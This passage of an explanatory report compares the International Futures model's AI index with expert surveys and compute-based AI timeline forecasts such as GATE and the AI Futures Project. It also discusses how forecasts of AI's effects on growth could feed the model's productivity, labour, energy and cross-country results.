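The forecast has now run for more than a decade, and it has been most wrong about reasoning. Reasoning was expected to be the slowest ability to develop, and steady growth would put it at about 2 in 2026. The 2017 paper listed few uses for it beyond helping to check mathematical proofs. By 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof could write computer-checkable proofs itself, and it solved three of that year's six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems in ordinary language, enough for a gold medal.

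AI's language skills have also improved much faster than the index. Part of the description of a 10 had nearly been met when the paper appeared. According to the paper, Microsoft's software had already cut its error rate in transcribing speech to 5.9% in 2016. The harder part was conversation on unfamiliar topics, but ChatGPT could already discuss almost any subject when OpenAI released it in November 2022. Chatbots still make mistakes, but they are much closer to the paper's 10 than to its 2.

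Robots are further behind. The 2017 paper's example was a 2016 Amazon shelf-stocking contest in which the winning robot had an error rate of about 16%. BMW and Mercedes-Benz have since tried humanoid robots in their factories, mainly for carrying and placing parts. These are still narrow jobs, but a score of 10 requires doing a wide range of tasks without preparation.

There is a good case that the best models of 2026 meet the paper's definition of general AI, since they handle many tasks they have never seen. They clearly fail the index's rule, if only because of robotics. Even so, the doubled-speed scenario, with general AI around 2030, now looks much closer to what has happened than the base case does.

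Besides getting the speed of progress wrong, the index treats the six abilities as separate technologies that mature on their own and later combine into general AI. General-purpose language models now also do mathematics and interpret images. Changing the parameters can't fix this mistake, because it is in the equations. Users of IFs can multiply the growth rates of the abilities and of machine IQ, but neither multiplier makes progress in language carry over to reasoning.

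### What AI changes in the rest of the model

When Scott and colleagues published the index, it affected nothing else in IFs. A machine with an IQ of 180 could appear in the model in 2090 without changing output, jobs or energy use. They proposed linking the index to productivity, labour and trade, but left that work for later. They had some figures to start from, including a McKinsey estimate that automation could raise global productivity by 0.8% to 1.4% a year. McKinsey and IFs measure productivity differently, but a boost of that size at the frontier could roughly double the leader rate of about 1% a year.

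There is no sign that the project has made these links. The University of Denver's Korbel School, which houses the Institute, doesn't mention them when it describes the Institute's later work on AI. That work includes a March 2026 brief for the UN's industrial development agency, co-written by the Institute's Taylor Hanna, which combines IFs projections with assumptions about automation. In the brief's moderate automation scenario, the world could need a billion new jobs by 2050.

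Hanna has argued that AI's path is uncertain but that the systems it will affect, such as population, education, infrastructure and government, follow more established patterns. IFs can therefore offer a firmer basis for exploring AI's effects than for forecasting AI itself. This argument is sensible where change is slow. For example, most of the people who will be working in 2045 have already been born. It is less convincing for productivity or the value of schooling, because capable AI could change the relationships that IFs would use to calculate its effects.

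## How the model compares with expert surveys and compute-based AI forecasts

Researchers mostly use expert surveys and compute-based models to forecast when AI will be able to do something, such as replace a company's programmers. IFs users mostly assume a rate of technical progress and calculate its effects on each country's income, schools or energy use. The 2017 index did give dates for AI, but they affected nothing else in the model. A survey's date for general AI therefore can't directly contradict an IFs forecast of world income. The methods can be compared on the same quantity only where a survey or compute-based model also gives a figure for economic growth.

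### When experts expect advanced AI

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task. The median answer was a 50% chance by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2060, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods. Changing the wording of the question made a far bigger difference. When Grace and colleagues asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date moved to 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the two dates should have been close.

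Survey forecasts also depend on who is asked. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of staff at the AI company Anthropic expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Surveys of AI researchers may be skewed in a similar but milder way, if people who are optimistic about the field are more likely to work in it.

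In the most recent survey of AI researchers, more than half of those questioned favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, as Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. This matters for forecasts that assume nobody will slow down, although it gives no timeline for AI development.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced a continuing survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Every month the institute questions the same group of computer scientists, economists, other specialists, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). This shows whether they have changed their minds, whereas a change between two separate surveys may only reflect who replied.

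The panel's eighth survey wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a top-10% professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert probability of 80% that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% probability and a median year of 2047.

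This implies only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), so the typical expert's overall median is probably in the late 2050s, though this is approximate because it combines separate medians. A headline saying "experts expect AGI by 2050" would therefore be misleading. Oddly, the panel also gave a later date than Grace's respondents, even though its definition of AGI excludes physical work and so looks easier to meet.

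The question also asks panellists to predict other panellists' opinions, and the Institute misreported the answers to an earlier question of this kind. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes how the Institute asked what percentage of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", then reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. Someone certain that 30% of the panel would choose "rapid" should answer 30, even if they think "rapid" has almost no chance of being the majority view. The Institute corrected its wording but maintained that the main findings stood.

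### Forecasts that events overtook

The same survey wave included a question about a benchmark from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The benchmark measures the length of software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how many hours the tasks take a human expert. When the survey opened, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. Experts expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

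Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for that year's research benchmarks were mostly accurate, and that forecasters overestimated progress on one. Short-range benchmark forecasts therefore have a mixed record, with more underestimates than overestimates, and forecasts for 2050 can't be scored yet.

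### What economists expect AI to do to growth

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest survey counterpart to an IFs growth forecast. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. It took eight hours on average, and although experts earned $100 an hour, only about 3% of the 4,866 invited completed it. Weighting the economists by experience and continent to better match those invited changed the results little.

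Respondents first forecast how they expected the American economy to turn out, then made the same forecasts assuming each of three levels of AI ability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI does half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it does almost all of the jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. AI agents in late 2026 often finish day-long software tasks, so part of the slow scenario is close to being met four years early.

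| Median forecast of annual US growth | Expected, 2025–29 | Rapid AI, 2025–29 | Expected, 2045–49 | Rapid AI, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The median economist expects growth to rise by only one percentage point even if machines outperform people at most work, but the range of plausible outcomes is wide. Each respondent also gave a low figure that growth had a 10% chance of falling below and a high figure that it had a 10% chance of exceeding. For rapid AI in 2045–49, the economists' median low figure was 1% and their median high figure was 7%.

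Taking the median of the respondents' high figures understates their disagreement, because it discards the most extreme answers. Karger and colleagues therefore also combined the respondents' whole distributions. For rapid AI in 2025–29, this raised the top of the economists' range from 5.5% to 6.4%. They found that most of the disagreement about long-run outcomes was about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less was about how soon it would arrive. Much of the uncertainty in an IFs growth forecast would therefore remain even if we knew exactly when AGI would arrive.

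### From computing power to automated research

Compute-based models start with physical quantities that people can measure. Companies buy more chips each year, the chips improve, and researchers find algorithms that need less computation for the same result. The modeller multiplies these together:

effective compute = physical computing power × algorithmic efficiency

The next step links effective compute to ability. In the AI Futures Project's model, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points to an index that combines many benchmarks. At some level on the index, AI can do a researcher's or programmer's work. Better AI then speeds up the search for better algorithms, which raises effective compute again. In models that include the wider economy, AI also does ordinary work, and the extra output pays for more chips.

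Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy produced an early and influential compute-based forecast in 2020. Cotra used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate the computation needed to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The model then estimated when somebody could afford that much computation. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, it gave a 78% chance of transformative AI by 2100. Cotra thought the model overstated the chance by 2030, because having enough chips does not guarantee that anyone knows how to use them. Cotra also thought it understated the chance by 2100, because researchers might find a cheaper route over 80 years.

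Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is the closest in form to IFs, since both are integrated assessment models that simulate a whole economy. It combines a compute-based model of AI with models of automation and growth. Investment is endogenous, so spending on chips can rise when automation is profitable, although adjustment costs limit how quickly it can grow. Innovation is also partly endogenous. In IFs, firms don't anticipate AI and the leader rate never responds to research. But GATE has no equivalent of the 188 countries in IFs, or of their schools, clinics and governments. Users can change GATE's parameters and policies in an online version, much as IFs users enter interventions.

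### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

The AI Futures Project, which became known for a detailed scenario called *AI 2027*, forecasts several milestones. At the "automated coder" milestone, a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The team's August 2026 update includes a simplified method with only three inputs. It begins with the uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that the part above 1 grows exponentially:

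future uplift − 1 = (present uplift − 1) × 2^(months ÷ doubling time)

Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the team, estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. The amount by which uplift exceeds 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. That puts the arrival of the automated coder in about May 2028. A doubling time of 3.6 months, which surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, would bring the date forward to about November 2027. With a five-month doubling time but a present uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly a lower bound, the date would be spring 2030.

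The evidence for these inputs is thin. Anthropic employees estimated an uplift of 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 in April 2026, but the first survey covered only heavy users of the company's coding tool. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because keen AI users were less likely to take part.

The full model can also use company revenue or METR's task lengths to place the milestone. All three approaches gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found encouraging. But the same few people chose the parameters for each, and the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. Hughes noticed the same tendency among world modellers in 1985.

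Task lengths are particularly hard to use as a guide. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticised an earlier version of the model because one of its 33 parameters, which determines whether each doubling of task length is easier than the last, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters, which makes it easier to understand but doesn't supply the missing evidence.

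The forecasts have changed quickly. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update changed little. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated from these figures that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of such a large effect by November at under 4%.

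The team now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The team also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Simple extrapolations put the AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. When the team kept only the runs of the full model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027. These dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, although the team is calling for one.

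### Why the dates could be wrong

AI ability may stop rising in line with training compute. The AI Futures Project concedes that treating training compute as a single number that determines ability is "increasingly fraught". The uplift method relies less on training compute because it measures AI's effect on real work, but it still assumes that the recent trend will continue.

Bottlenecks are a more serious objection. Good training data may run short, experiments take time, and programmers can't hand over work to an AI they don't trust. Eli Lifland thought modelling data separately would probably lengthen the forecast a little. Brendan Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, partly to allow for unknown problems. These adjustments are sensible but rest on judgement, so the final forecasts partly reflect the opinions of a few experts, as a small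 survey would.

The AI 2027 team's record is better documented than that of IFs. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to 75%. The result depended on how they combined the measures, but they had published numbers that could turn out wrong and checked them within a year. By November the estimated acceleration from AI was five months ahead of the scenario, though this is a different measure from the overall pace.

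| | IFs | Expert surveys | Compute-based models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main inputs | Country data and an assumed leader rate | Respondents' judgement | Computing power, algorithms and estimates of AI's usefulness |
| AI | Users enter its effects by hand | Respondents forecast it or take it as given | Calculated inside the model |
| Probabilities | None attached to scenarios | Collected from each respondent | Given for AI Futures dates; GATE users compare settings |
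| Country detail | 188 countries | United States only in Karger and colleagues | No set of linked national economies |
| Feedback from AI to research | None | Only in respondents' reasoning | Central to the forecast |
| Record | A hand-adjusted historical run and no audit of forecasts | Mixed, and more often too slow | Short, self-graded and heavily revised |

### Joining the methods

A user could enter a growth path from a survey or from GATE as the IFs leader rate, just as Hughes entered the American slowdown for the historical run. IFs would then calculate the effects on poverty, schooling and public budgets in every country. This would be more useful than leaving the rate at 1% while the evidence on AI changes.

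The survey's headline figures need converting before they can be used as the leader rate, because they measure GDP and the leader rate measures productivity. Economists in the survey expect rapid AI progress to add one percentage point to American GDP growth by 2045–49. Entering that whole point as productivity growth would count some investment twice, because faster productivity growth brings in more investment and IFs already adds this itself. With a typical capital share of one third, about 0.7 points of extra productivity growth would eventually raise GDP growth by a full point. Using a growth path for the whole world would cause a further problem, since it would already include poorer countries' catch-up.

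The model's labour-market results would be the first to go wrong. In the IFs production function, higher productivity makes workers more valuable, and there is no term for machines taking over their tasks. Karger and colleagues report that, if AI advances rapidly, experts expect the share of American adults in the workforce to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the fall. They also cite a model by the economist Anton Korinek in which growth exceeds 18% a year while wages collapse unless governments redistribute income. If a user entered only the faster growth, IFs would show a richer country with more tax revenue and less poverty, but would miss the lost wages. The user would have to add changes in employment and inequality separately.

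IFs forecasts of energy demand would be unreliable for a similar reason. The model estimates demand largely from income, using relationships from economies in which data centres used little power. Growth that comes from running vast numbers of chips could need much more electricity per dollar of output. Health might also change faster than income would suggest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* lists a 10-year jump in life expectancy as a possible effect of rapid AI progress. In the 2016 IFs base case, life expectancy takes most of a century to rise by about 15 years.

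The largest distortion would probably be between countries. Every country in IFs inherits the leader rate, so an AI boom in California would raise productivity growth in Chad at once, before any catch-up premium. In reality, Chad would first need electricity, computing power and firms able to use AI. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have argued that AI could concentrate profits in the richest economies and make it harder for poor countries to grow in the ways they did in the past. A user could offset the boost country by country, but would then be entering by hand the differences that the model was meant to calculate.

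Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2021), in *Simulating Endogenous Global Automation*, built a model that handles this better. It divides the world into 17 regions and workers into three skill groups, and each region adopts an automation technology only when it is profitable there. Automation favours capital and highly skilled workers, so wages can diverge within regions as well as between them. The model still takes the technologies as given and does not link computing power to what machines can do. Connecting such a model to a compute-based forecast would address adoption and wages more directly than raising the leader rate in IFs, though researchers would still need IFs for detail on schools, health and government.
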